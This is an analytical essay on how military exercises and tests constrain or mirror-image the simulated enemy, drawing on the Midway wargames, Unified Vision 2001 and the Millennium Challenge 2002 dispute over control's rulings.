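# Mirror-Imaging and Constrained Red Teams in Military Exercises and Testing

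## How exercises and tests represent an enemy

Military exercises, wargames and weapons tests usually include a stand-in for the enemy. A field exercise may use a battalion of the same army in different uniforms, a wargame may use a few officers in the next room, and a radar trial may use a target drone or software. The modern practice goes back to Prussia in the 1820s, when an officer named von Reiswitz and his son wrote the rules of a *Kriegsspiel* (war game) that the chief of the Prussian general staff introduced to the army. Other countries soon copied it.

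What people learn from an exercise or test depends on how the enemy's stand-in behaves, and the stand-in can mislead them in two ways. The organizers may restrict it by forbidding some of its moves or deciding their outcomes in advance. Its players may also assume that the real enemy reasons as they do.

### The parts of an exercise

*Blue* is the side whose plan, unit or system is being examined. *Red*, or the opposing force (OPFOR), plays the enemy. A third group, called *control* or the white cell, runs the event, rules on what happens and can overrule either side. Control may be a single umpire or several hundred people at different sites.

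Before an exercise begins, its designers write a setting (the geography and the strategic situation) and a scenario (the story of how the crisis came about). These determine much about Red, including what weapons it has and whether the war has already started. Control then works through a timetable of events called the master scenario events list (MSEL). It also keeps "injects" in reserve, such as a report of refugees on a road. McCue, a CNA analyst who had spent four years at the US Marine Corps' laboratory for trying out new equipment and tactics, writes in *The Practice of Military Experimentation* (2003) that injects are used to push events onto a desired path.

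*Adjudication* is control's ruling on what happened when the two sides met. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) lists four methods. In free adjudication the umpires use their professional judgement, and in rigid adjudication they apply rules and data that the designers fixed in advance. Semi-rigid adjudication starts from the rules, but the umpire can modify or overrule the result. In consensual adjudication the players and umpires decide the outcome collectively.

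In *free play*, each side chooses its own actions, and either can win. *Scripting* means that someone fixes an action or outcome in advance, or orders it during play. Most large events mix the two.

### One salvo, from order to ruling

Suppose that during an exercise Red's commander orders twenty anti-ship missiles fired at a Blue convoy. The missiles aren't really fired, so a series of people decide what would have happened, and at each step someone can change the result.

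1. **Red's arsenal.** Months earlier, the scenario's authors gave Red twenty of these missiles and not two hundred, and put the launchers within range.
2. **Permission.** Control can forbid the launch, or postpone it because the events list has the convoy reaching port that evening. Red may also have orders to follow a threat doctrine, a written account of how planners expect the enemy to organise and fight, and the doctrine may leave no room for such an attack.
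3. **Passing the order.** A real commander's order travels through staffs and radios, and some of it goes astray. Red's players often sit in one room and simply agree. CIMSEC, an online forum on maritime security, has carried the complaint that this lets Red combine strategy and operations with an ease that Blue cannot match, whether or not Red has free play. Here the distortion runs in Red's favour.
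4. **Detection.** Control tells Blue what its radars see, often through a computer simulation. Somebody chose the detection ranges, and a well-timed inject can give Blue extra warning.
5. **Interception.** Say the model gives Blue a 60% chance of shooting down each missile, independently of the others. On average eight get through. At 80% the average is four, so an analyst who typed in the higher figure would have halved the damage without ever meeting Red.
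6. **The ruling.** Chance matters too. Even at 60%, twelve or more missiles get through in about one run out of eighteen. An umpire may find twelve hits excessive and rule that there were eight.
7. **Telling the victims.** Until word reaches the ships, they go on fighting. In the Marine Corps field experiments that McCue describes, the controller near a long-range weapon had to radio a controller near its target. Meanwhile the "dead" sometimes shot somebody, who then expected to come back to life on learning that the killer had already died.
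8. **What counts afterwards.** Control can refloat the ships and carry on, as it did in Millennium Challenge 2002, a very large American exercise.

The UK Ministry of Defence calls the sixth step moderation, and accepts it as a way to steer a training event or to remove the extremes from an analytical one. But it adds that the habit can sideline conclusions about how vulnerable a plan is to bad luck. Twelve hits on a convoy is one such conclusion.

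McCue thinks control has little choice but to allow refloating when an early defeat would rob an experiment of its value. But Red may conclude that control will repeat the fight until Red loses, and so stop trying. Afterwards, everyone may also treat the defeat as an aberration and remember only the second, more favourable run. McCue's answer is to tell everyone involved that the first result stands, and to report it as *more* valid than the second, since it came from free play and the second from control's decree. This seems right, though it may be hard for an organisation whose new idea has just lost.

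Control has to intervene to some extent. Somebody has to choose the interception figure, for example, because no navy will sink a real convoy to check it. Intervention becomes a problem when the people doing it have a stake in the result, or when everyone forgets that it happened. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a study by an advisory committee to the US Secretary of Defense, describes a flagrant case of the first problem. In May 1942 the Japanese fleet staff spent four days gaming its plan for the attack on Midway. Rear Admiral Ugaki, who presided, set aside the umpires' rulings when they went against the Japanese side. During the same game someone asked how the carrier force would respond if American carriers appeared on its flank, as they later did in the battle. The reply was vague, and nobody followed it up.

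A more ordinary problem is forgetting to include something. McCue recalls a Marine Corps experiment in which the controllers had no procedure for making helicopter missiles and cannon miss, so they scored every shot as a hit. A later write-up said these weapons had "proved remarkably effective".

### Training, experiment and test

How much freedom Red should have depends on what the event is for.

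A scripted enemy can serve training well. A company practising crossing a minefield under fire needs the fire to come at a planned time, when ambulances are in place. If Red did something cleverer instead, the company would miss the practice it came for. However, the UK Ministry of Defence cautions against training games with so many predetermined events that the players' decisions stop mattering, and the Marine Corps Association's *Free Play Training* cites the military theorist William Lind for the stronger view that most exercises should be free play between two opposing forces. The disagreement is probably narrower than it looks, because a script is fine for drilling a procedure, but a commander learning judgement needs an opponent who can punish a bad decision.

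An experiment is different, even if it uses the same troops in the same fields. McCue defines it by three parts: an event with more than one possible outcome, a question with more than one possible answer, and a matching between outcomes and answers, which the experimenters nearly always state beforehand. In McCue's example, litmus paper may turn red or blue, the sample may be an acid or a base, and everyone knows in advance which colour means which. A chemist would learn nothing from paper that always turned red. Similarly, if control has fixed the result of a battle between a new concept and its enemy, only one outcome is possible, and McCue would call the event a demonstration. For commanders who dread a bad result, the Defense Science Board writes, "Concepts can fail; experiments fail only if nothing is learned." It also judged Millennium Challenge 2002 to have been more demonstration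 than experiment.

Giving Red more freedom, however, makes an experiment harder to control. Slides from the Army Test and Evaluation Command note that some people consider an experiment rigorous if it has realistic scenarios and an unrestricted, adaptive threat, while others want fewer variables, tighter control and more trials. These aims conflict because a Red that adapts never presents the same problem twice. McCue describes a series of urban experiments in which the Marine Corps wanted low-grade infantry as the enemy. It used combat engineers because it expected them to be inept, but they fortified the buildings. The same unit also played Red in the first four experiments and improved each time, while the Blue units were all new to the experiments. Comparing the first experiment with the fourth would therefore partly measure Red's improvement. Experimenters cannot easily average such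 effects away, because most struggle to run a two-sided event even five times.

Testers try to determine whether a particular system works, and they follow a strict protocol almost regardless of how things are going. McCue's laboratory once tried out a target-locating device that plainly malfunctioned from the start. Testers would have continued and reported that it did not work. Because the laboratory was running an experiment, it had the manufacturer's representative fix the device, which took a few minutes, and then measured its accuracy.

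A scripted enemy is useful for measurement. If testers fly the same drone on the same course a hundred times, they can calculate a radar's detection rate and compare two radars fairly. But the rate applies only to that drone on that course. An *operational test* is supposed to establish whether a system does its job with typical users in realistic conditions, and an enemy who has studied the radar will choose another course. Test results can differ greatly from results in war. McCue repeats a figure from the strategist Herman Kahn about a German anti-aircraft gun: testing suggested that one round in four would hit, but the wartime average was one in 5,000. Kahn attributed much of the difference to the unusual skill of the test crews, so the example is weak evidence about scripted targets, but it shows how large the gap between tests and war can get.

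Organisers often want several of these things from one event. Francis McHugh of the US Naval War College advised against this in 1966, in a passage that the UK Ministry of Defence still quotes. He said organisers should choose either to give commanders practice in making decisions or to give them information for decisions, and design the game for that purpose. ALSSA, a US centre for doctrine shared between the services, described a combined training exercise and experiment as a nontraditional arrangement that brought difficulties as well as opportunities. The training could, for example, limit the experiment. If a thousand paratroopers have a landing to practise, Red cannot be allowed to close the airfield beforehand, even if the experimenters want to know whether it could.

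### Three kinds of red team

"Red" also appears in *red team*, a group that an organisation sets up to challenge its own plans, programmes and assumptions. The Defense Science Board identifies three kinds.

- **Surrogate adversaries** play the enemy or a competitor. The opposing force at the US Army's National Training Center is one, and so is a group that attacks its own side's computer network or invents counters to a weapon still in development.
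- **Devil's advocates** criticise the organisation's plans and may offer alternatives. The Board's example is a 1998 committee on the ballistic missile threat under Donald Rumsfeld, which looked at the same data as the intelligence agencies and came to different conclusions.
- **Sources of independent judgement** are mostly advisory boards. Often they serve the sponsor as a sounding board.

An opposing force is therefore one kind of red team, though most red teams do not fight. The UK Ministry of Defence uses the term more strictly, reserving "red team" for the critics and calling the people who play the enemy a "red cell". The difference matters in practice because exercise control can overrule an opposing force during a battle, while a devil's advocate does not fight one and is easier to ignore.

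### Constraint and mirror-imaging

The Defense Science Board's list of problems with surrogate adversaries includes a Red too weak to give Blue an interesting problem, perhaps for lack of resources. It separately lists a Red that fails to capture the adversary's culture and "instead mirror images".

Someone outside Red imposes a constraint, for example by withholding missiles, vetoing a launch or changing a ruling. That person could have decided otherwise, and an investigator can in principle identify them. *Mirror-imaging* is the assumption that an adversary has one's own values, reasoning, habits or knowledge. The planners who write the scenario and the officers who play Red make this assumption themselves. It leaves no order for an investigator to trace, because Red leaves out moves that nobody thought of.

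Mirror-imaging and constraints on Red need separate remedies. If Red already thinks like Blue, it will still do so with every restriction lifted, only with more freedom to act. A tightly scripted Red, on the other hand, could represent the enemy fairly faithfully if the script's author knew that enemy well.

The US Navy's games before the Second World War show how much free play can anticipate, and perhaps its limits. Admiral Nimitz said in 1950 that officers at the Naval War College had re-enacted the war with Japan in so many ways that nothing in it surprised them except the kamikaze attacks, which "we had not visualised". He did not suggest that an umpire had ruled suicide attacks out. The omission may not have been due to mirror-imaging, since the Japanese themselves adopted the tactic only towards the end of the war and the officers may simply have failed to foresee it. But more free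 play of the same sort, among the same officers, might well not have produced the idea.

Some cases fall between mirror-imaging and constraint. McCue found that players without explicit guidance would do something puzzling and explain afterwards, "We thought you wanted us to do that." No one had ordered them to do it, but they were guessing what control wanted instead of what the enemy would want. This counts as constraint because clear guidance from control would have prevented it.

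Analysts can avoid part of the problem by asking what any competent opponent could do. The US Navy took this approach in a programme that began in the early 1970s to find out how the Soviet Union might threaten American missile submarines. Its analysts worked from physics and operational realities instead of trying to think like Soviet officers. This leaves less room for mirror-imaging, but it does not show which of the possible attacks a particular enemy would choose.

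## How an opposing force is held to an expected script

If an exercise's controllers bar the enemy's best attack, Blue can do well against every other attack and still lose the first real battle.

### What barring one attack does to the result

Suppose Blue has to defend an air base, and the threat doctrine lists four ways to attack it. Over many trials, Blue wins 90, 85, 80 and 75% of the time against them. The enemy could also send small drones from a nearby town, and Blue would win only 20% of those battles. Control does not allow this fifth attack, because the doctrine omits it and nobody wants drones over the town. The testers report Blue's average of 82.5% against the four permitted attacks.

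An enemy who is free to choose will send the drones, which leaves Blue with a 20% chance.

Part of the error comes from averaging the four, which suits an enemy who picks among them at random, as few enemies do. If the testers had reported Blue's worst result instead, the figure would have been 75%. The other 55 points of error come from the ban on drones, and a better summary of the trials would not have removed them.

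The drones lower Blue's chances even if the enemy is not certain they are its best option. If the enemy sends them with probability *q*, and is otherwise equally likely to pick any of the other four attacks, Blue wins 82.5 − 62.5*q* per cent of the time. Blue wins 70 per cent of the time if the enemy chooses at random among all five attacks (*q* = 0.2), and is more likely to lose than to win once *q* passes 0.52.

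The general rule is that the worst result over the permitted actions can never be lower than the worst over all feasible actions. Let *F* be the set of everything the enemy could do, *P* the part of it that control permits, and *w(a)* Blue's chance of winning against action *a*. Then:

min { *w(a)* : *a* in *P* } ≥ min { *w(a)* : *a* in *F* }

This holds because every action in *P* is also in *F*, and adding actions to a set cannot raise its minimum.

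The rule assumes that Blue fights the same way throughout, but if Blue had met the drones in training, it might have found a way to counter them. The rule also assumes that the enemy could do everything control permits. If control gives Red weapons that the enemy could never obtain, the test may be too harsh. The rule gives the direction of the error but not its size. If a barred attack is feeble, barring it leaves the worst result unchanged. The trials cannot show whether a barred attack is feeble, because ten thousand more battles against the four permitted attacks would measure the 82.5% more precisely without testing the drones.

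### Who writes the enemy's doctrine

Threat doctrine narrows Red's choices long before anyone plans a particular exercise. In the US Army, it comes from the intelligence staff of the Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC), which is responsible for the Army's training and manuals.

According to The Lightning Press's *FM 100-2 Series*, when the Army founded its opposing force programme in 1976, it defined an opposing force as a unit of American soldiers portraying a unit of a potential adversary. At first, every such force reproduced the organisation and doctrine of one named country, in practice the Soviet Union. The opposing force at the National Training Center, in the Californian desert, fought in the Soviet style.

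After the Cold War the Army moved away from this model. A draft of TRADOC's *Light Opposing Force (OPFOR) Operational Art Handbook* (1994) describes the command's plan to base the training centres' opposing forces on a general set of enemy capabilities. In 1999 TRADOC set up an office called the Red Franchise, which, according to the Defense Science Board, wrote an "instruction manual" on how opposing forces should be composed and behave. The office drew heavily on outside experts and had considerable independence from the organisations that used its work. According to the foreword to the U.S. Army's *Opposing Force Operations* (2004), the Army changed its approach because nobody could predict whom it would fight next, or where.

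The U.S. Army's *Opposing Force Tactics* (2011), a training circular, describes a composite enemy that combines features of many real armies and irregular groups, and calls for a "challenging, uncooperative sparring partner". All Army training venues are supposed to use this force unless a unit is rehearsing for a mission against a specific country. Dunn (2020), a branch chief on TRADOC's intelligence staff, explains that analysts reviewed the tactics of states and other armed groups around the world and kept the best, partly because no single real enemy could challenge a brigade in every task it might have to perform. The staff was also preparing manuals on Russian, Chinese, North Korean and Iranian tactics for units that need a specific enemy.

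Central authorship gives brigades from different bases a comparable enemy and helps protect the opposing force from its own habits, since American soldiers left to themselves might use American tactics even with different vehicles. A composite of best practices may also be harder to beat than most of the armies it draws on.

But the composite tests Blue best on tasks Blue already has to practise, because planners start from those tasks and look up the Red tasks that would oppose them. They can easily leave out an attack that corresponds to no American task, such as the drones from the town. Because the composite doesn't copy any single real army, no one can find the omission by comparing it with an original. Analysts could compare a copy of the Soviet army with the real one, but it prepared soldiers for only one enemy.

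Doctrine also ages. Dunn wrote in 2020 that many of the composite manuals were nearing ten years old, with an update due to start in the 2021 fiscal year. An opposing force that follows such a manual faithfully will fight according to how the world looked when the manual was written.

Large exercises often add a *persona*, a written character for the enemy commander. The scenario writers supply it, and the exercise director can enforce it, as he did in Millennium Challenge 2002 when he refused Red's request to use chemical weapons. A persona can help stop a retired American general from playing a foreign dictator as if the dictator thought like him. But it also turns an intelligence estimate into a rule. If the analysts have misjudged how far the dictator would go, the exercise can't reveal their mistake, because Red's commander will be told that going further is out of character.

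### An equal chance to win

On paper, the U.S. Army calls for a good deal of free play. Its regulation *Combat Training Center Program* (2018) requires each training centre to provide a "freethinking" opposing force "with an equal chance to win". The centres must also write scenarios with open outcomes and let the consequences of commanders' decisions develop fully.

The same regulation allows the opposing force's capabilities to be adjusted to suit Blue's training objectives. Under the 2011 circular, the training requirements determine whether Red's capabilities are basic, sophisticated or a mixture. Someone else therefore decides what forces Red's commander has, even if the commander is free to use them in any way.

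Matching Red's strength to a brigade's skill makes sense for training, but it makes the results hard to interpret. If control weakens Red for a poor brigade and strengthens it for an excellent one until each brigade wins half its battles, their win rates show only that control judged the adjustment well. This matters because the U.S. Army also expects commanders to consider feedback from the centres when they assess whether a unit is ready to deploy. The observers' detailed comments may help with that assessment, but the number of victories does not.

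Two sets of U.S. Army slides suggest that some exercises did not allow free play even when the Army's most senior officer, the chief of staff, asked for it. In the first, an archived set on exercise design, Army staff complained that the training centres' rules constrained the opposing force to "give Blue a chance to train". They wrote that the chief of staff's guidance on an equal chance to win was "not evident in all events". The second, *Simulating the Operational Environment*, lists constraints from exercise directors that departed from the opposing force manuals and ruled out free play. Both sets appear to be from the early 2000s, so they are weak evidence about current practice.

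### Proof of each Red capability

Before an exercise, control may ask Red to show that the enemy could have each weapon on its list. Van Riper (2002), a retired Marine Corps general who commanded Red, wrote in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* that his staff had to supply detailed supporting information for every capability they wanted, and that the standard for acceptance seemed high. Blue, meanwhile, had weapons that were years from service, including a laser carried by an aircraft.

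Van Riper was a party to the dispute that followed, but *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) gives a similar account, drawing on interviews with most of the senior officials involved. The scenario was set in 2007. Red was supposed to use only what the enemy was likely to have by then, while Blue could use equipment that the Pentagon did not plan to field until much later.

Red should have to provide some proof of its capabilities. Otherwise it could give itself undetectable submarines, and Blue would learn nothing from losing to them. It can also be reasonable to give Blue future weapons when the purpose is to find out how it might use them. But when Red is held to a stricter standard of proof than Blue, Blue's success shows at most what would happen if its new equipment worked and the enemy acquired nothing unexpected in the meantime.

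Analysts also tend to get evidence about enemy weapons late. The Defense Science Board described standard intelligence assessments of missile threats as limited extrapolations from what analysts had seen. By definition, they have not seen an enemy's improvised or secret weapons, so strictly requiring evidence keeps many potentially useful surprises out of an exercise.

Red can sometimes supply the proof by building the weapon. The Board describes an American missile defence programme that gave small groups of young officers and civilian engineers a problem to solve using ordinary commercial software, electronics and machine tools, without classified information about the defences. The groups often built working countermeasures, several of which flew in flight tests. This is strong evidence that an enemy with modest means could do the same. However, the Board could not tell whether the work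 had much effect on the missile defence programme.

### Hours, boundaries and safety rules

Exercises with real troops, aircraft and computers face limits that have little to do with the enemy. Range authorities and safety officers impose many of them, and others come from the exercise staff's working hours.

In Millennium Challenge 2002, paratroopers and Marines called away from their normal training could take part during a 36-hour period. Control also declared the hours from 9 p.m. to 9 a.m. "non-experimental". According to Van Riper, the original rule barred Red from starting any significant attack in those hours except in response to Blue. The explanation given was that control lacked the staff to run Blue's side and the simulations around the clock. Red could fire its ballistic missiles only during set periods and with advance notice, because the organisers had tied the simulation to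 real-world systems.

None of this was necessarily dishonest, but the night rule prevented Red from attacking for half of every day. Blue's staff did not have to show that they could detect an attack at three in the morning or keep making sound decisions after several nights of alarms. An enemy that knew it was weaker in daylight would presumably have started with night attacks.

The rules at the training centres are more permanent. To protect the environment, the National Training Center's *Exercise Operating Procedures* (2018) puts all dry lakebeds off limits and keeps tracked vehicles out of other areas unless they have clearance. Contractor-run supply convoys for Blue normally travel between 8 and 11 a.m. and between 1 and 4 p.m. Red may attack convoys that cross a certain line but may not capture the contractors.

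A contractor should not have to spend the night as a prisoner in the desert, but an exercise that shields truck drivers is a poor test of whether Blue's supplies would get through, because a real enemy might find them a more attractive target than tanks. Limits on an exercise can also favour Red. The fixed hours, for example, could help an ambush because Red would know roughly when to expect the trucks.

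A less visible limit is on Red's ability to hide. When Blue attacks, the staff playing its higher headquarters can send it up to what the National Training Center calls a 75% read, which means grid references for the defenders' company positions and the obstacles supporting them. This is meant to stand in for intelligence that a real brigade would receive from satellites and other sources, which the centre cannot reproduce in full. The practice is reasonable if real intelligence would reveal as much, but if Red's camouflage and decoys would have fooled those sources, Blue receives information it would not have had in war.

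Cyber red teams also pose a safety risk, because they may attack networks in real use and a mistake could shut down something important. In the United States they operate under a Department of Defense instruction, summarised in *Pentagon Defines Scope, Authorities of Cyber Red Teams* (Edwards, 2024). The instruction authorises them to imitate a potential adversary's attack capabilities, expose vulnerabilities and demonstrate how those vulnerabilities affect a military mission. A team may test systems the department is buying, assess the vulnerability of existing operations, or serve as the cyber part of an opposing force. The instruction also sets out who must evaluate the risks of each assessment.

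A foreign intruder needs no such authorisation. If a team gains control of a ship's navigation network during a test but the rules forbid switching it off, the testers have to estimate how well the crew would have coped without it, and they may overestimate or underestimate. A test also has a closing date, while an intruder can wait months for an administrator to make a mistake. If a team fails to get in during a two-week test, the result shows only that the system withstood that team, using the methods it was allowed, for two weeks.

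### Rulings that cancel a result

Control can let Red make its move and then change the result. The Japanese war games before Midway are the most famous example, although the surviving accounts differ on what happened.

The Defense Science Board took its story of Admiral Ugaki overruling the umpires from a 1955 book by the former Japanese naval officers Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of Midway*, an official US Navy account, focuses more on how Red played. The Japanese officer commanding the American side did what Admiral Nimitz later did, with results close to those of the real battle. The umpire ruled his actions "impossible", and the Japanese losses were restored. In the usual telling, the restored ships were aircraft carriers.

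Ruling Red's move impossible prevents anyone from learning what it would have done, whereas restoring the ships accepts the move but cancels its effect. The two accounts are also hard to reconcile. If Red had just attacked the carriers from the flank, the players would presumably have had more than a vague answer to the question about such an attack. The two incidents may belong to different parts of the four-day game, or one account may have been embellished in retelling.

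Ugaki may have had a defensible reason for restoring the sunken carriers. The games also covered the operations planned to follow Midway, and the staff needed the carriers to rehearse those. But the staff could have restored them for the later operations and still examined what had sunk them.

The Board's account suggests that nobody insisted because the commands that would have to carry out the plan did not know it well, so they followed the lead of the Combined Fleet staff during the game. Many of their officers left dissatisfied, especially with the low estimate of American strength. Overruling the umpires was thus only part of the problem, because these officers also did not tell the staff about their doubts.

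People remember Midway because the battle went badly. Umpires have surely overturned many results that no later battle repeated, and people don't talk about those. The case shows that a cancelled result can contain a real warning, but not how often this happens.

A more recent case is Unified Vision 2001, an American experiment. *Pre-9-11 Exercise Forecasted First War of 21st Century* (Garamone, 2002), an article for the Pentagon's press service, reports that Joint Forces Command, Central Command and Special Operations Command took part in May 2001. The scenario was a major regional threat from the Middle East. An official of the experimentation office later boasted that Nostradamus could not have predicted the next war any better.

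Van Riper commanded Red in this event too, playing a landlocked regional power. At a crucial moment, according to Zenko, control told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of Red's deeply buried ballistic missiles, even though Blue's commander had never known where they were. Control had assumed that by the time of the imagined war, American radar and other sensors would be able to find them.

This ruling was optimistic even on generous assumptions. If Blue had a 90% chance of finding and destroying each missile, independently of the others, it would destroy all 21 only about 11% of the time. To have an even chance of destroying them all, it would need a success rate of nearly 97% per missile. The chances might not be independent, since one very good sensor could find the whole group and one good deception could hide it. But that uncertainty is a reason to vary the assumption and see how much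 the result changes.

Control could not test sensors that did not exist, which was a legitimate problem. It could have stated the assumption openly and studied what Blue might do with such sensors. According to Zenko, Joint Forces Command instead reported to Congress that the experiment had corroborated its ideas about "effects-based operations", an approach in which commanders choose attacks for their wider effect on the enemy. Van Riper said this was untrue. The missiles' destruction, at least, could not support the claim, because control had assumed the success it was supposed to test for. An accurate forecast of the next war's setting does not make the ruling more credible either.

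### Orders to Red's units

Control can also bypass Red's commander and tell Red's units what to do. The exercise director usually has this authority and often uses it to protect a scheduled event, such as a parachute landing. In Millennium Challenge 2002, the director constrained Red, and even forbade it to fire on Blue's transport aircraft.

Such an order affects more than one engagement. Once Red has left its air defences silent, the paratroopers hold ground they might never have reached, and both sides plan their next moves around them. An analyst who wants to know how Blue would have done against an enemy free to choose its own actions therefore has to discard the landing and everything that depended on it, which may be most of what happened afterwards.

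If control keeps a log of its messages, the analyst can at least find the hour at which Red stopped making its own decisions.

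## The attack and the control orders in Millennium Challenge 2002

Control's messages show that Red's commander stopped making Red's decisions on 29 July, the sixth day of Millennium Challenge 2002, which ran from 24 July to 15 August. That day, the exercise director began bypassing the commander and sending orders to Red's staff.

The commander, Paul Van Riper, quoted the messages in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, a report he finished three days before the event ended. The Pentagon kept it secret for more than two decades. The journalist Nate Jones requested it in 2013 while working at the National Security Archive, a non-profit group that presses for the release of government records. According to the National Security Archive (2024), five agencies reviewed the request, and the Pentagon took eleven years to release part of the report.

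Van Riper was a party to the dispute, and according to Zenko he already thought the new concepts were dangerous and doubted that control would play fair. He also saw only Red's half of the event. The organisers had cut his computer off from Blue's and control's data, and filters removed Blue's true positions from Red's workstations. He is therefore a good witness to the orders Red received but a weaker one to what Blue was thinking. His account can be checked against Zenko's interviews with senior people on both sides and the 752-page final report by Joint Forces Command, the headquarters that ran the event.

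### What the experiment was meant to find out

Congress had ordered the experiment, and U.S. Joint Forces Command (USJFCOM) used it to test the idea of *rapid decisive operations*. American forces would defeat a regional power quickly, without a long build-up, by knowing the enemy very well and striking at what mattered most to it. The command published its hypothesis in March 2002 (USJFCOM 2002). The hypothesis was that the American forces of 2007 could carry out a rapid decisive operation against a determined enemy of that year if a joint headquarters had an "operational net assessment" and used effects-based operations, drawing on every kind of national power.

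An *operational net assessment* was a study of the enemy as one connected system. Analysts pooled what they knew about the enemy's politics, economy, society and armed forces, and tried to predict the effects of putting pressure on any part of the system.

The hypothesis is wrong if Blue has the headquarters, the assessment and the method but still cannot defeat the enemy quickly. To test this, the command had to let Red stop Blue if it could.

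The planning papers that Van Riper quotes leave some doubt about whether the command wanted to run this risk. The purpose stated in the exercise directive was to "demonstrate and assess" the concept. The analysis plan defined success as validating, refining, modifying or revising the concept, and did not list rejecting it.

The event cost $250 million and took more than two years to prepare. In its final report, USJFCOM called it the largest joint experiment the United States had ever conducted, with over 13,500 service members taking part. Real troops, ships and aircraft operated at nine sites, while people at 17 others fought in simulation. General Kernan, who headed the command, explained in a Pentagon briefing published as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002) that the organisers had joined 42 separate simulations, built by different services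 for different purposes, into one. Some of the worst disputes about the first battle concern faults in the connections between these simulations.

Blue had 350 people under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, who took the job at short notice after the Army sent the originally chosen headquarters to Afghanistan. Red had 90 people. Gary Luck, a retired Army general, led the control group.

### What each side was allowed to have

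The scenario was set in a Middle Eastern country recovering from an earthquake. A rogue general controlled the south, had seized islands in a disputed waterway and had chemical weapons. Van Riper played the general, and a former ambassador played the country's Supreme Leader. Each hid his real plans from the other, as Van Riper confirmed when he read the ambassador's notes afterwards.

According to the March pamphlet, Blue would fight with the forces and capabilities of 2002. By July, Blue's list had grown to include two land-attack destroyers of a planned new class, an underwater listening system that had no approved requirement, and the airborne laser. Blue's ships also carried a new version of the Standard missile that could shoot down ballistic missiles.

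Van Riper checked the last of these against the Navy's own plans. The first 50 of the new missiles were due in 2008, a year after the imagined war. During the event Blue fired 117 Standard missiles in this role. Even if all 50 had arrived a year early, 67 of the missiles Blue fired would not have existed. He argued that nobody should draw conclusions from Blue's success against ballistic missiles, which is hard to dispute given these numbers.

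Red was limited to weapons that such a country could plausibly own. It had ballistic missiles, coastal anti-ship missiles, Russian-designed air defences, aircraft, sea mines, small boats, midget submarines and the nerve agent sarin. It could also call on several terrorist groups with aims of their own. The simulation did not properly represent some of the equipment meant to protect Red's best air defence missiles, the SA-20s, so these missiles were more exposed to guided bombs than they should have been.

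Apart from missile defence, Van Riper did not say how much these inequalities mattered. He thought the event too coarse for anyone to tell.

### Red's reasons for striking first

Red lost some of its options before the event formally began. In the scenario, seventeen days passed between the last preparatory session and the opening day, and Red planned to use them to lay mines and fire on American ships from unidentified merchant vessels. Control refused because Blue could not have adjusted its orders during the gap. As a result, an American carrier group, an amphibious group and a minesweeping force were already inside the Gulf when play started.

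The next few days looked like the approach of war to Van Riper.

- On 23 July Red received a formal diplomatic warning that American forces would use "all necessary means" to stop certain actions by the rogue general.
- A declaration dated 25 July made eight demands, to be met by 10 a.m. Eastern time on 27 July. According to Zenko, the last demand was surrender.
- Red tried twice to open talks, and Blue rebuffed it both times.
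- On 26 July Red rehearsed its attack, flying about two-thirds of the planned number of aircraft but keeping them over land. Blue did not react.
- Early on 27 July a second amphibious group came through the straits.

President George W. Bush's administration had also just announced a policy of pre-emption, and Blue's new concept depended on Blue choosing when the fighting started. Van Riper wrote that his character "saw no option" except to strike first. In Zenko's account, Van Riper decided to attack once the carrier group entered the Gulf. That cannot be quite right if the carrier group was there from the start. The arrival of the second amphibious group, as the trigger, fits the 2002 report better.

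The case for striking first depends on how likely a Blue attack seemed. Suppose Red values peace at 1, being attacked after waiting at 0, and striking first at 0.3. Waiting then has an expected value of 1 minus the probability of a Blue attack, so striking first is better if that probability is above 70%. An ultimatum with a deadline raises Red's estimate of the probability. Talks, even insincere ones, might have lowered it, and Van Riper was puzzled that Blue did not use them to hide its intentions.

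This impression was partly accidental. Control staff told him afterwards that Blue had run many information operations (broadcasts, leaflets and other attempts to influence Red), but that somebody had failed to pass most of them on. He also conceded that control could never have let negotiations succeed, because thousands of real troops were waiting to practise a landing.

### The strike

Red planned its communications so that Blue would have little to intercept. Couriers carried the most sensitive orders, and control towers directed aircraft with flashing lights instead of radio. Commanders who had known one another for years worked from general instructions, so they needed few messages once the attack began.

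Red appears to have attacked on 27 July, judging by the dates in the report. Zenko describes missiles fired from shore, from commercial ships and from aircraft flying low in radio silence, while speedboats packed with explosives made suicide attacks. Red wanted everything to arrive at once because a fleet's defences can engage only so many missiles in a given time. If they could engage ten a minute and never missed, they would stop sixty missiles spread over six minutes, but forty would get through if all sixty arrived within two minutes.

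Blue's defences, built around the Aegis radar and missile system, could not keep up with the attack. Van Riper told Zenko that it was over in "five, maybe ten minutes". Bell said that Red had "sunk my damn navy".

In his own report, Van Riper wrote that several unconventional assets had "minimal effects". These included small boats (the speedboats in most retellings), fishing vessels, pirates, midget submarines and captured freighters. A reporter at the September briefing said that Van Riper had blamed cruise missiles for most of Blue's naval losses.

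Blue had some warning. According to an intelligence assessment dated 15 July, which Van Riper quotes, Red's aircraft were practising over water and appeared to be training to hit a valuable American ship with air-launched and surface-launched weapons at nearly the same moment. This was a fair description of the attack that came twelve days later. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the command's experiments and could see both sides, said at the briefing with Kernan that he knew the strike was coming and wondered why Blue's staff did not. He thought Bell had sensed it from talking to other commanders. Cash accepted that the operational net assessment, one of the main ideas under test, had failed here, a finding that holds regardless of how many ships sank.

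### Nineteen ships or four

Zenko reports that 19 Blue ships were sunk, including the aircraft carrier, several cruisers and five amphibious ships. Jones, in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, also gives 19. An account from the newsletter *Inside the Pentagon*, quoted by OODA Loop, instead describes an attack on a fleet of 16.

A retired naval officer with 30 years in surface ships made the ship-by-ship assessment in Van Riper's report. He had commanded the unit that taught damage control and firefighting to crews in the Pacific, so he had a good idea of what a missile hit does to a ship. He classed the lost ships as either destroyed or out of action. They included major warships and four amphibious ships, one fewer than in Zenko's account. If the figure of 19 combines the two groups, "sunk" is probably too strong a word for some of those ships, because a ship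 that is out of action may still be afloat.

Control ruled that Red had destroyed four ships. None was a major warship or an amphibious ship, so they must have been supply ships or other support vessels. Control listed several vessels as fully operational that the expert had listed as destroyed or out of action. The expert had also put the amphibious ship *Cleveland* out of action, but control ruled that it was damaged and could still make 15 knots. If 19 is the right starting figure, control gave Blue back 15 ships.

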